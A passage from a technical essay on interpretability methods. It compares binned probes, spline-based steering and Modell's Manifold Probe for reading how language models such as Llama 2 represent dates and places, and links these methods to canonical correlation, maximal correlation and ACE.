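where Ψ(z) is the weight vector for the concept value z. If the network really encodes a field, Ψ should change smoothly with z. A classifier for unrelated categories such as cats and horses has no reason to show this pattern.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tried this on Llama-3.2-1B. A counting-task study by Gurnee and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that networks store features on curved manifolds, partly motivated their work. Their prompts were long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The concept was the mean μ, which took nine values from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and the team trained one nine-way classifier per layer.

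Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Probes for neighbouring values had similar weight vectors, and a weight vector interpolated between those for 300 and 400 resembled the one trained for 350. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the scale. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probes form a field over a curved manifold and that no single direction would work for the whole range.

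The accuracy alone would not support the claim about curvature. Suppose the activations contained nothing but a number t on a straight line, and let cₖ be the centre of bin k. The squared distance from t to cₖ is t² − 2cₖt + cₖ². Since t² is the same for every bin, the nearest bin is the one with the highest value of

cₖt − cₖ²/2

This score is linear, so a multiclass probe can sort points on a straight line into bins perfectly. Separate yes-or-no probes for each bin could not, because a middle bin has other values on both sides. Sarfati and colleagues found separate probes less effective and used the multiclass version. The test on other pairs has a similar weakness. Even on a straight line, a threshold between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side, so failure to separate them is evidence of curvature only if the threshold can be adjusted for each pair.

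They also distinguish how a network stores a value from how a probe reads it. For example, activations can lie on a spiral surface in three dimensions while the classes depend only on position along one axis. All the weight vectors are then parallel, although the manifold is strongly curved. The arrangement of the weight vectors thus describes the directions that separate the classes, and may look much simpler than the manifold.

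### What bin width costs

Binning assumes that all values within an interval are interchangeable and that the boundaries fall in sensible places. With decades as bins, 1980 and 1989 have the same label, while the labels for 1989 and 1990 are as different as those for 1950 and 2020. The classifier's training loss doesn't account for the order of the bins, so it penalizes confusing distant decades no more than confusing adjacent ones.

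For slowly varying functions the loss is small. If the values are evenly spread over K equal bins, and the probe always predicts the middle of the right bin, it misses a share 1/K² of the variance. For the year, seven bins lose only 2%. Fast functions suffer much more. A wave that repeats every ten years vanishes in ten-year bins, because each bin averages over a full cycle. In general, for a wave of period T and bins of width h, the share of the variance that survives is

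(sin(πh/T) / (πh/T))²

provided there are at least three bins per cycle. Four bins per cycle preserve 81% and ten preserve 97%. A researcher who chooses decades has therefore ruled out finding anything that varies within a decade.

Narrow bins need more data. Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates would give about 4,500 examples per class with seven bins, but only about 440 with one bin per year. At 4,096 weights per class, the number of weights would rise from about 29,000 to 291,000. Interpolating between neighbouring weight vectors, as Sarfati and colleagues did, removes some of the need for extra data, but only if the readout is smooth.

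The input can also limit how narrow the bins can usefully be. With 100 numbers in a prompt, their average typically differs from the true mean by 10, so classes 10 apart would overlap no matter how precisely the model encoded the numbers. The nine values in the experiment were 50 apart, so the high accuracy doesn't show how much narrower the bins could have been.

### A curve through the averages

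A third approach reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. If the nuisance is independent of the concept, the averages trace the manifold up to a constant shift.

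They fitted a second spline to the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They first took square roots of the probabilities, which makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ. The table gives the correlation, across pairs of answers, of distances along the behaviour curve with distances along the activation curve and with straight-line distances between the activations. The last two columns are for steering, in which the researchers replaced the activation with points on a path from one answer to another. These columns give the accumulated deviation of the model's outputs from the behaviour curve, so lower is better.

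| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less remarkable than they look, because both splines pass through the letters in the same known order, so distances along both grow with the number of steps between two letters. Even if one curve had equal steps and the other had steps twice as long in its first half as in its second, the correlation would still be about 0.96. Distance along a curve also doesn't reflect how the curve bends. The low correlations for straight lines are more informative, because they show that the activations for ages and months lie on strongly bent curves.

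Steering provides causal evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between days that were not adjacent. Near the middle of the straight line, some paths made unrelated words more likely than any single answer. Some of the curve's advantage is built in, because it passes through the average activation for each intermediate day, and inserting Wednesday's average should produce something like Wednesday's output. But Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the behaviour curve. The resulting paths lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. On weekdays, R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line, while on ages it was only 0.47 against 0.24.

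Sarfati and colleagues saw the same contrast with their lists of numbers. When they steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Wurgaft and colleagues report a still larger gap for a small network trained to predict frames of a simulation in which a car drives out of a valley. They cut the car's position into bins and averaged the activations in each. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. However, they computed the "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and the bin averages, so both curves come from the same measurements. The decoded images are better evidence. On the straight path the car blurred and then jumped to its destination,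 whereas on the curved path it moved smoothly up the hill.

These experiments show that the bends in the manifold affect what the model does, but they give little guidance on which number a probe should predict. The averages for the seven weekdays are seven points in 64 dimensions, and unless those points are specially arranged, a linear formula can assign any seven numbers to them without error. The same holds for 12 months and 26 letters. Which functions a probe can read depends on how individual activations scatter around the averages, and averaging discards that information.

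Fitting the spline also requires knowing how the values are arranged. Wurgaft and colleagues, who knew in advance that weekdays form a cycle and ages a sequence, list this requirement as a limitation. Once the curve is fitted, distance along it is a natural scale that doesn't depend on calendar units. A linear probe may still predict that distance poorly, as it does the raw angle on a circle.

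## Learning the target together with the probe

A list of candidate targets contains only shapes someone has thought of, and a curve through average activations ignores how individual activations scatter around it. The Manifold Probe, introduced by Modell in May 2026, fits the target and the probe's weights in a single calculation that uses every activation. Its first stage finds the functions of the concept that a linear formula predicts best from the activations, and its second finds the directions in activation space along which the network encodes those functions.

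### The joint objective

For n pairs of activations xᵢ and concept values zᵢ, the first stage minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

over the function f, the weights w and the intercept b. The first two terms are ordinary ridge regression, with f(zᵢ) in the place of a fixed label. The third is a smoothing penalty, where

J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz

measures how sharply f bends. A straight-line function of the year costs nothing, while a function that wiggles from month to month costs a lot.

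Three constraints apply to the values of f on the training examples:

- mean zero: Σ f(zᵢ) = 0
- variance one: (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ)² = 1
- no correlation with any feature fⱼ found earlier: Σ f(zᵢ)fⱼ(zᵢ) = 0

The constraints stop the probe from returning a constant or repeating the same feature. The variance constraint also makes the error easy to interpret, because the average squared error of a target with variance one is 1 − R². The probe therefore finds features in order of how well the activations predict them. f₁ is the most predictable function of the concept, and f₂ is the most predictable function uncorrelated with f₁, and so on.

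A computer cannot search over all functions, so Modell writes f as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions h₁, …, h_m:

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + β_m h_m(z)

The unknown function is then determined by an unknown list of numbers β. His basis functions are cubic B-splines. A cubic spline is made of cubic polynomials joined at points called knots, where their values, slopes and second derivatives match. B-splines are a standard set of smooth, bump-shaped functions, each nonzero on at most four neighbouring intervals between knots, and every cubic spline on those knots is a weighted sum of them.

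For release dates he used 280 knots, about one every three months between 1950 and 2020. For places he multiplied bumps in latitude by bumps in longitude, with 40 knots for latitude and 80 for longitude, which gives roughly 3,200 overlapping patches on the map. He deliberately made both bases too flexible, and the smoothing penalty limits how much of that flexibility f can use.

The researcher still makes assumptions about the concept when choosing the basis. For weekdays, the researcher could use bumps that wrap around from Sunday to Monday, or seven yes-or-no indicators, which assume no order. With one indicator per decade, f becomes a step function, as in binning, except that each decade's number is learned from the data.

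### An eigenvalue problem

Although f and w are both unknown, the problem has an exact solution. Put the activations into a matrix X with one row per example, and the values of the basis functions into a matrix H, after subtracting the mean of every column. The vector Hβ then lists the values of f on the training data. For any fixed β, the best weights are the usual ridge solution:

w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹XᵀHβ

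Putting this w back into the objective leaves a cost that depends on β alone:

βᵀMβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here A converts any list of labels into the ridge probe's predictions for them, and S is the matrix for which βᵀSβ equals J(f). The variance constraint becomes βᵀΣβ = 1, with Σ = HᵀH/n. Minimising one quadratic expression while holding another at 1 is a standard problem in linear algebra, and its solutions satisfy

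Mβ = νΣβ

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. An ordinary eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales. Here, M and Σ map β to vectors that differ only by the factor ν. The solution with the smallest ν gives the first learned feature, and the next smallest gives the second. Solutions with different ν are automatically uncorrelated, so they satisfy the uncorrelatedness constraint. The calculation needs no starting guess and, unlike neural network training, cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

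Multiplying both sides by βᵀ gives βᵀMβ = ν, so each eigenvalue is the cost of its own feature. When both penalties are zero, that cost is the sum of squared errors. The feature's total sum of squares is n, and therefore

ν/n = 1 − R²

With penalties, ν also includes the terms that penalize large weights and bending, so 1 − ν/n understates the training R². Neither number measures performance on held-out data.

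A noisy circle shows what comes out. Suppose z is an angle, with all angles equally likely, and a network stores it in two activations:

x₁ = √2 sin z + noise of variance 0.25

x₂ = √2 cos z + noise of variance 1

The factor √2 gives the sine and cosine a variance of one. With unlimited data and no penalties, the first learned feature is √2 sin z, because x₁ is the cleaner activation. Its R² is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and its eigenvalue is 0.2n. The second is √2 cos z, with an R² of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Any function of the angle that is uncorrelated with both, such as sin 2z, has an R² of zero.

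### Reading directions and writing directions

The network in this example stores the angle as a circle, but the weights w₁ = (0.8, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.5) would suggest an ellipse with one axis only 63% as long as the other. Regression shrinks the weights on noisy activations, so the weights reflect the noise as well as the shape.

The second stage corrects for this by reversing the regression. For each learned feature, Modell predicts the activations from the feature:

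minimise Σ ‖xᵢ − u f_k(zᵢ) − c‖² over the vectors u and c

The solution u_k is the covariance of the activations with f_k, and the estimated manifold is

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where d is the number of features the researcher keeps. On the noisy circle, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), and φ̂(z) is exactly the circle √2(sin z, cos z). A single activation x also gets a position, if the probe's predictions w_k·x + b_k replace the values f_k(z) in the sum.

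The two kinds of direction can differ in more than length. Suppose the concept contributes only to the first activation and the same nuisance η contributes to both, so that x₁ = f(z) + η and x₂ = η. The best probe subtracts one from the other, since x₁ − x₂ = f(z) without any error. Its weights are (1, −1). But the concept never touches x₂, and the second regression returns u = (1, 0). In general, without penalties,

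w_k = C⁻¹u_k

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. For decoding a date, the researcher needs w. Anyone who wants to draw the manifold, or change the date that the activations encode, needs u.

### Alternating between two regressions

Modell prefers in practice to reach the same solution by a longer route, called alternating least squares. It starts from some guess at f and repeats two steps:

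1. Hold f fixed and fit w by ridge regression, as if f(z) were an ordinary label.
2. Hold w fixed, fit a smooth function of z to the predictions w·x, remove its correlation with earlier features, and rescale it to variance one. The result is the new f.

A full round multiplies β by one fixed matrix and then rescales it. This is power iteration, which converges to the matrix's leading eigenvector, here the same β that the closed form gives. Suppose the first guess on the noisy circle is an equal mixture of the sine and cosine features. Each round multiplies the sine's coefficient by 0.8 and the cosine's by 0.5 before rescaling, so the cosine's relative size falls by a factor of 0.625. It is below 10% of the sine's after five rounds and below 1% after ten. A first guess of exactly √2 cos z would never change, because it contains none of the sine, but a random start avoids this almost surely.

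The longer route is attractive because each step is an ordinary penalised regression, and statisticians already have quick formulas for choosing λ_w and λ_f from the data. Modell proves that the procedure converges when these penalties are fixed. If the procedure readjusts them in every round, the matrix also changes, and the proof no longer applies directly.

The second step also shows what the probe rewards. For a given w, the best f(z) is the average of w·x over all inputs with the value z, rescaled. In the additive model of the activations, x = φ(z) + η(ξ) with an independent nuisance, the resulting score is

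R² = Var(w·φ(z)) / (Var(w·φ(z)) + Var(w·η(ξ)))

The numerator is the spread of the averages along w, which a curve fitted through them would also capture. The second term in the denominator is the scatter around the averages, which such a curve ignores. A large bend in a noisy direction can therefore rank below a small bend in a less noisy one. Learned features also depend on the dataset, because a different mix of dates changes the variances.

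### Canonical correlation and maximal correlation

With the penalties removed, the first stage is a much older method. Set λ_w = λ_f = 0 and assume that X and H have no redundant columns. The matrix A becomes P, the projection that gives least-squares predictions from the activations, and the eigenvalue problem reads

Hᵀ(I − P)Hβ = (ν/n)HᵀHβ

which rearranges to

HᵀPHβ = (1 − ν/n)HᵀHβ

This is the equation of canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Here the two sets are the activations and the basis functions. The squared correlation between the feature Hβ and its best linear prediction PHβ is βᵀHᵀPHβ / βᵀHᵀHβ, and the β that maximizes this ratio satisfies the equation above. The squared canonical correlation is 1 − ν/n. Hotelling introduced the method in 1936. According to *From Common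 Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), his examples included schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores.

If the basis becomes rich enough to approximate any function of z, the first canonical correlation approaches

max corr(f(z), w·x), over all functions f and all weights w

This is maximal correlation with one side restricted. The unrestricted version lets both variables pass through arbitrary functions:

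ρ*(X, Y) = max corr(θ(Y), φ(X)), over all functions θ and φ

Here φ is a function of X, unrelated to the representation manifold. Statisticians call this quantity the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, after three authors who worked on it from 1935 onwards. Rényi showed in 1959 that it is zero only when the variables are independent, and that it equals 1 whenever some non-constant function of X equals some function of Y.

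The second property explains why the restriction on x matters. If x could be transformed freely, as in a nonlinear probe, and the activations determined the date exactly, every function of the date would reach a correlation of 1, and the Manifold Probe could no longer rank them. Karakasis and Saad warn more generally that a high correlation between transformed variables may come from the transformations themselves, especially when they can be very flexible. The Manifold Probe runs this risk both in learning f and in fitting several thousand weights to the activations.

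For variables with finitely many values, maximal correlation can be computed from the joint probability table P(x, y). Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026), in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, divide each entry by √(P(x)P(y)) and take the singular value decomposition of the result, which splits the table into ranked pairs of patterns. The largest singular value is always 1 and corresponds to the constant functions. The second largest is the maximal correlation ρ*, and its patterns give the two functions that achieve it. Kinjo and Ohkubo also point out that this is canonical correlation analysis on yes-or-no indicators of each variable's values, whose linear combinations include every function of that variable.

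They applied it to a model of a magnet with 2³² configurations, whose spins were divided into two groups. The best function for each group depended only on that group's magnetization. It was a straight line above the magnet's transition temperature and close to the sign of the magnetization below it. Fixing the magnetization itself as the observable would have given the right scale above the transition temperature but a worse one below it.

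When the distribution is unknown and only a sample is available, someone has to estimate the two functions. Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, a report whose journal version followed in 1985, did this with an algorithm they called alternating conditional expectations, or ACE. It begins with θ(Y) = Y, scaled to variance one, and then repeats

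φ(X) ← E[θ(Y) | X]

θ(Y) ← E[φ(X) | Y], rescaled to variance one

On a finite sample, ACE replaces each conditional expectation with a smoother that averages over neighbouring data points. Painsky and Tishby (2017), in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit*, justify the steps. With θ fixed, the covariance of φ(X) and θ(Y) is the average of φ(X) times E[θ(Y) | X], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when φ(X) is proportional to that conditional expectation. Huang and Xu (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets*, treat the version with several uncorrelated functions on each side, and describe ACE both as a power method and as alternating least squares. The alternating form of the Manifold Probe is therefore ACE with ridge regression in place of the average given X and a penalised spline in place of the average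 given Y.

Breiman and Friedman also proved that maximising the correlation and minimising the squared error give the same functions, and that the smallest unexplained share of variance is 1 − ρ*². In one test they generated 200 points from y = exp(sin x + ε/2), with normally distributed noise ε. The plots showed a logarithm for y and a sine for x, although the algorithm was given neither function. A researcher might have guessed the logarithm because y is positive and skewed, but the sine is less obvious.

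Their second application used a target that Harrison and Rubinfeld had fixed, the logarithm of the median house value in each of 506 census tracts around Boston. Harrison and Rubinfeld had predicted it from 13 variables, six of which they had also transformed. ACE fitted only a mild transformation of the original dollar values, which suggested that the logarithm was too strong. The unexplained share of the variance fell from 0.20 to 0.11. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the new target, because ACE also transformed the 13 predictors. The two shares also refer to different targets, and both were computed on the data used in the fit.

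*Dimension Reduction Based on Canonical Correlation* (Fung, He and colleagues, 2002) is the closest forerunner of the Manifold Probe, but keeps the predictors linear. It computes the canonical correlations between a set of predictors and a B-spline basis of the response, and applies the method to the tuition fees of American colleges with twenty variables. Fung and colleagues presented the method as a refinement of sliced inverse regression, which cuts the response into slices and averages the predictors in each one. They replaced the slices with splines, much as splines replace decades in a probe for dates. They controlled the flexibility of the target through the number of knots, without a smoothing penalty. They wanted to find the few combinations of predictors that matter for the response, and the functions of the response were a by-product, whereas an interpretability researcher is equally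 interested in both.

### What a fixed target's score consists of

The learned features explain the scores of fixed targets too. Assume unlimited data and no penalties, and take any fixed target f with mean zero and variance one. Write it as

f = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where a_k is the correlation between f and f_k, and where the list ends with functions that no linear probe can predict at all. Since f has variance one and the features are uncorrelated, the squares a₁², a₂², … add up to 1.

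Let g_k be the best linear prediction of f_k. Least-squares predictions add up when targets do, so the best prediction of f is a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …. In canonical correlation analysis the predictions for different features are uncorrelated with one another, and the variance of g_k is R²_k, the score of the k-th feature. The variance that the probe explains is therefore

R²(f) = a₁²R²₁ + a₂²R²₂ + …

The score of a fixed target is therefore a weighted average of the learned features' scores, with weights that depend on which features the target resembles. No fixed target can score higher than the first learned feature. A low score can mean that the activations carry little information about the concept or that the target is made mostly of poorly encoded features, and the formula distinguishes these two cases.

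On the noisy circle, only two features have scores above zero. For the raw angle, from −π to π, a₁² is 6/π² ≈ 0.61, the same as its score on the circle without noise, and a₂² is zero. Noise lowers its score to 0.61 × 0.8 ≈ 0.49.

| Fixed target | Share on sine feature | Share on cosine feature | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin z | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| cos z | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| sin(z + 45°) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
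| Whether z is positive | 0.81 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Raw angle z | 0.61 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Raw angle, measured from 90° | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The last two rows describe the same angle in the same activations and differ only in where zero is placed. Moving zero by a quarter turn lowers the score from 0.49 to 0.30. A binary label for whether the angle is positive scores higher than the angle itself because it correlates more strongly with the sine.

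The formula is only approximate when the fit uses penalties or limited data. A learned feature can also do worse than a good fixed target on held-out examples, because searching for f reduces precision somewhat.

### Time and place in Llama 2

Modell tested the probe on two of the datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. After filtering, one contained 29,503 songs, films and books, and the other contained 17,381 places in the mainland United States. He fitted the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, using activations from the last token of each name at every layer of Llama 2 7B. At each layer he kept adding features until their held-out R² stayed below zero.

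The best feature of time was very close to the calendar year at every layer, and its score followed that of an ordinary ridge probe for the year. The smoothing penalty favors this result because the penalty is zero for a straight line. With almost 15,000 training examples, this bias should be slight unless the penalty is very large.

The best feature of place outscored both latitude and longitude (the paper has "time" here, evidently a slip for "space"), but this doesn't show that the two coordinates were poor choices. A straight diagonal axis, say from Florida to Washington State, is a linear combination of latitude and longitude and might also outscore both. Comparing the feature with the best such combination would have shown how much its curved part adds.

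The number of readable features is stronger evidence that these manifolds bend. A flat map would have only two uncorrelated features, both mixtures of latitude and longitude, just as a straight timeline has only the year. But three features of place scored well above the others throughout the network, and Modell found several features of time. Their scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as the year's did.

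The argument relies on the nuisance being independent of the concept, which is doubtful for these works. A direction that separates films from songs could therefore vary with time, and the probe would include it in the time manifold. Similarly, a direction that separates lakes from mountains could vary with location and be included in a map.

Modell got the features that pick out decades and states by using a method called Varimax to rotate the top five features of time and the top 32 features of place at layer 16. The five rotated features of time scored 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34.

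Those scores are lower than the 0.79 or so that a probe for the year achieves, and much of the gap comes from the rotation, which spreads the year's high score over all five decade features. Each rotated feature is a mixture of the original five, so its score is a weighted average of theirs, and a rotation leaves the total unchanged. The five scores add up to 1.97. If the year accounts for about 0.79 of that, the other four original features average about 0.3.

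Five features also cannot completely separate the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, because seven yes-or-no indicators that always add up to 1 still have six independent patterns after their means are subtracted. The qualifier is therefore necessary in Modell's statement that the decades are "approximately" linearly separated. The places have 32 features, which is more than the decades have but still too few to give each of the 48 mainland states its own.

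### Steering along the learned curve

None of this establishes that Llama 2 uses the curve. To test that, Modell fitted a three-dimensional time manifold φ̂ at each layer and used its points as steering vectors. For a target year z, he changed the activation at the last token of a work's title to

x + αφ̂(z), with α = 100

and let the model finish a sentence about the work's release date. The test covered 1,400 works from the held-out half, with 200 from each decade. Every prompt went through one intervention for each of the 32 layers and 70 target years, or 2,240 in all, which makes about 3.1 million interventions for the whole experiment. The measure of success was the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

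The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 they did no better than leaving the model alone. Success and the best layer also varied a good deal with the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, steering hardly affected the total probability that the model would answer with a year, so it was still completing the sentence sensibly.

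The collapse after layer 15 happens even though the release date stays about as readable in the later layers as in the middle ones. A likely reason is that the model has by then already passed the date from the title to later words in the prompt, where it produces the answer. Whatever the reason, a high R² at layer 25 describes information that the model no longer uses at that position, at least for this prompt.

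φ̂(z) estimates the whole contribution of the year z to the activation, relative to the average title. With α = 1, the work's true year would therefore remain in the activation alongside the new one. Setting α = 100 makes the new year far outweigh the true one, but it also pushes the activation far outside the range that names of songs and films normally produce. The experiment therefore shows that Llama 2 responds to these directions in an orderly way, but it is less direct evidence of what the model does with them at ordinary strength.

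Modell compares the steered model with the unsteered one. This is enough to show that steering changes the answers. The answers also tended to follow the target year, and a random disturbance of the same size would not cause this. But the comparison cannot show that learning the target helped. The natural way to test that would be to compare against steering along the single direction for the calendar year, which a fixed-target analysis also provides.

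There is some reason to expect the curve to do better. Llama 2 rescales the activations to a standard size before each layer, so with steering this strong, the direction of the steering vector matters much more than its length. A single direction can then represent little more than "early" and "late", and its steering vector would be close to zero for a year near the dataset's average. The learned curve points in a different direction for each year. Running both versions on the same prompts would show how much of the measured success depends on the two extra features, which is still unknown.

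## How a learned target can collapse

A regression with a fixed target can lower its error only by predicting that target better, but a probe that also learns its target can lower its error by making the target easier to predict. If this goes too far, the target collapses, meaning that it becomes constant, repeats an earlier target or keeps only a trivial part of the concept. The constraints in the Manifold Probe exclude constants and repeats, but they still allow a target that keeps only a trivial part of the concept.

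### Constants and copies

The joint objective has perfect solutions that ignore the activations. One sets f, w and b to zero, and another sets f(z) = 1, w = 0 and b = 1. The penalties don't rule these out, because the penalty on the curvature of f is zero when f is constant, and the penalty on the size of w is zero when w = 0.

Excluding these solutions takes two constraints. Requiring f to have mean zero excludes f = 1 but allows f = 0, while requiring the average of f² to be 1 does the reverse. Together, the constraints force f to vary with the concept.

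The variance constraint also prevents a more gradual failure. Dividing f, w and b by 100 divides the squared error by 10,000, although the probe extracts the same information. Alternating least squares would gradually shrink them on its own if it didn't rescale f in every round. On the noisy circle, only about 1% of the sine feature would remain after 20 rounds.

If the researcher looks for a second feature without adding a constraint, the probe returns a copy of the first, because the search for f₂ is the same problem as the search for f₁ and has the same solution. Requiring only that f₂ differ from f₁ would hardly help. On the noisy circle, sin(z + 10°) has an R² of 0.79, while the cosine, the only other feature the probe can read, has an R² of 0.5, so the probe would return a long series of slightly shifted sines.

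Requiring features to be uncorrelated excludes the shifted sine. Modell proves that, with unlimited data and an independent nuisance, this requirement is enough to recover every feature the manifold represents. For any weights, the best target averages out the nuisance, so it must be a linear combination of the manifold's coordinates. If the manifold spans d dimensions, d uncorrelated features of this kind span the space of such combinations.

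Uncorrelated features can still carry overlapping information. If z is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, then z and z² are uncorrelated, even though z determines z². Counting the features therefore gives the number of dimensions the network uses to represent the concept, rather than the number of dimensions in the concept itself.

### Settling for an easy fragment

A target can satisfy all these constraints and still leave out nearly everything about the concept. Domanovitz and Erez (2019), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, construct two integers that share only their last binary digit:

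X = C + 2A₁ + 4A₂ + 8A₃

Y = C + 2B₁ + 4B₂ + 8B₃

All seven digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so X and Y each range from 0 to 15. Only C contributes to their covariance, which is therefore Var(C) = 1/4. The variance of each integer is (1 + 4 + 16 + 64)/4 = 85/4. The ordinary correlation is

(1/4) / (85/4) = 1/85 = 3/255 ≈ 0.012

Now let f(Y) be −1 when Y is even and 1 when Y is odd, and let the function of X be defined the same way. Both functions have mean zero and variance one, and they always agree, so the maximal correlation is 1. But X barely helps predict Y. The best guess is 7 if X is even and 8 if X is odd, which lowers the typical error from 4.61 to 4.58. With more digits the two integers become practically independent, but the maximal correlation stays at 1.

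Domanovitz and Erez point out that maximal correlation is still a good measure of whether two variables share any features, which is often what interpretability researchers want to know. If a layer contains only the parity of a number, then parity is the right answer, and a probe for the number itself would miss it.

The problem arises when the activations contain more information about Y. Domanovitz and Erez add a second observation, equal to Y plus a little noise. It would reveal Y almost exactly, but the maximal correlation is already 1 without it, so the optimal prediction does not use it.

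They also ran Breiman and Friedman's ACE algorithm on a continuous version. Y was uniform between 0 and 1. One predictor was the remainder of Y after division by 0.2, which traces a sawtooth, and the other was Y³ with stronger noise. ACE learned a sawtooth for the target and made almost no use of Y³, although only Y³ indicates which tooth the value lies on. (The paper gives the noise variances as 0.01 and 0.2, but these are probably standard deviations, since a variance of 0.01 would be three times that of the sawtooth itself.)

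### Do later features recover the rest?

One reply is that the first feature was never meant to be the whole answer. In the Manifold Probe, anything it leaves out can still appear in a later feature. A small example supports this. Let z be an integer from 0 to 15, and suppose a network stores it in two activations:

x₁ = −1 if z is even, 1 if z is odd

x₂ = z + noise, with 1% of the variance of z

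The first learned feature is parity, with an R² of 1. The second must be uncorrelated with parity, so it is z with the parity component removed:

f₂(z) ∝ z − 7.5 − x₁/2

This feature takes the same value for 0 and 1, the same value for 2 and 3, and so on. It contains exactly the three binary digits that parity leaves out, so the two features together determine z. Its R² is 0.99.

The full list of scores also distinguishes this case from the original pair of integers, which the maximal correlation alone cannot do because it is 1 in both cases. The scores here are 1 and 0.99, whereas the integers share only parity, so parity scores 1 and every function uncorrelated with it scores 0.

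The reply works only if the researcher keeps enough features. If a network stored a dozen unrelated fragments of the date without noise, the calendar year could rank thirteenth despite a score of 0.99. Modell's survey of the layers in Llama 2 avoids this problem because he kept adding features until the held-out scores stayed below zero. His steering experiment used only the first three features. This did little harm for release dates, where the year ranked first, but for another concept the relevant feature might rank below third and be left out.

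Even a complete list of learned features can be hard to interpret. In the example, no single learned feature is the size of the number, because f₂ lacks the part that parity already captures. A researcher who suspects that the size is there can recover it by regressing z on the two features, but this uses a fixed target again.

### Should the target keep the concept in order?

Requiring f to increase with z would have ruled out parity. Statisticians debated such a restriction in the 1980s, after ACE had shown how flexible a learned target could be. In *The Monotone Smoothing of Scatterplots*, Friedman and Tibshirani (1983) combined local averaging with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to a set of points, and used the combined method to find transformations of a response. In *Monotone Regression Splines in Action*, Ramsay (1988) built splines that never decrease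 and applied them to both responses and predictors.

Commenting on Ramsay's paper, Hastie and Tibshirani defended the restriction for the response but not for the predictors. A model that predicts f(Y) is of little use for predicting Y unless f can be inverted, and a function that rises and then falls cannot be. Transformations of the predictors don't need to be inverted, so Hastie and Tibshirani saw no reason to restrict them. In a probe, the concept is the response, so their rule would restrict f but not transformations of the activations.

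Breiman disagreed, saying he knew of few cases in which he would insist on monotone transformations. He argued that "Finding non-monotonicity can lead to interesting scientific discoveries." He added that if the right transformation is monotone, an unrestricted fit will be nearly monotone anyway.

Modell's results support Breiman on both points. The best feature of time in Llama 2 was nearly the calendar year, although nothing forced it to be monotone. The features that pick out single decades rise and fall, so a monotone probe could not have found them. But the sawtooth experiment is a counterexample to Breiman's second claim. A useful monotone transformation of Y was available, but ACE selected the sawtooth because it scored higher. When Domanovitz and Erez restricted the target to be monotone, the algorithm relied on Y³ instead, despite its stronger noise.

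Buja and Kass (1985), in *Comment*, a response to the ACE paper, warned that optimal transformations can mislead when the association is weak. For points spread evenly over a disc, the ordinary correlation between the coordinates x and y is zero, but transforming them to x² and −y² raises it to 1/3, the highest any transformations can reach. The dependence is real, since a point with a large x can't also have a large y. But the learned target no longer separates positive from negative values, and the best prediction explains only a ninth of its variance.

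Requiring the learned target to be monotone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss dependence that isn't monotone. *Statistical dependence* (Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve, 2018) gives the textbook case Y = X² with X symmetric around zero. Ordinary correlation is zero, and rank correlations also fail because they measure monotone dependence. If an activation stored only the square of a concept's value z, a probe for z would score 0, while a probe free to learn f(z) = z² would score 1.

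### A compromise with limits on the slope

Requiring that f never decrease is also not enough to prevent collapse, because f can be flat wherever prediction is difficult. Domanovitz and Erez let Y be uniform between −10 and 10. The observation X equals Y when Y is above 9, and is otherwise random noise between −1 and 1. A target that stays constant up to 9 and rises afterwards reaches a correlation of 1, although X gives no information about where Y falls within the lower 95% of its range.

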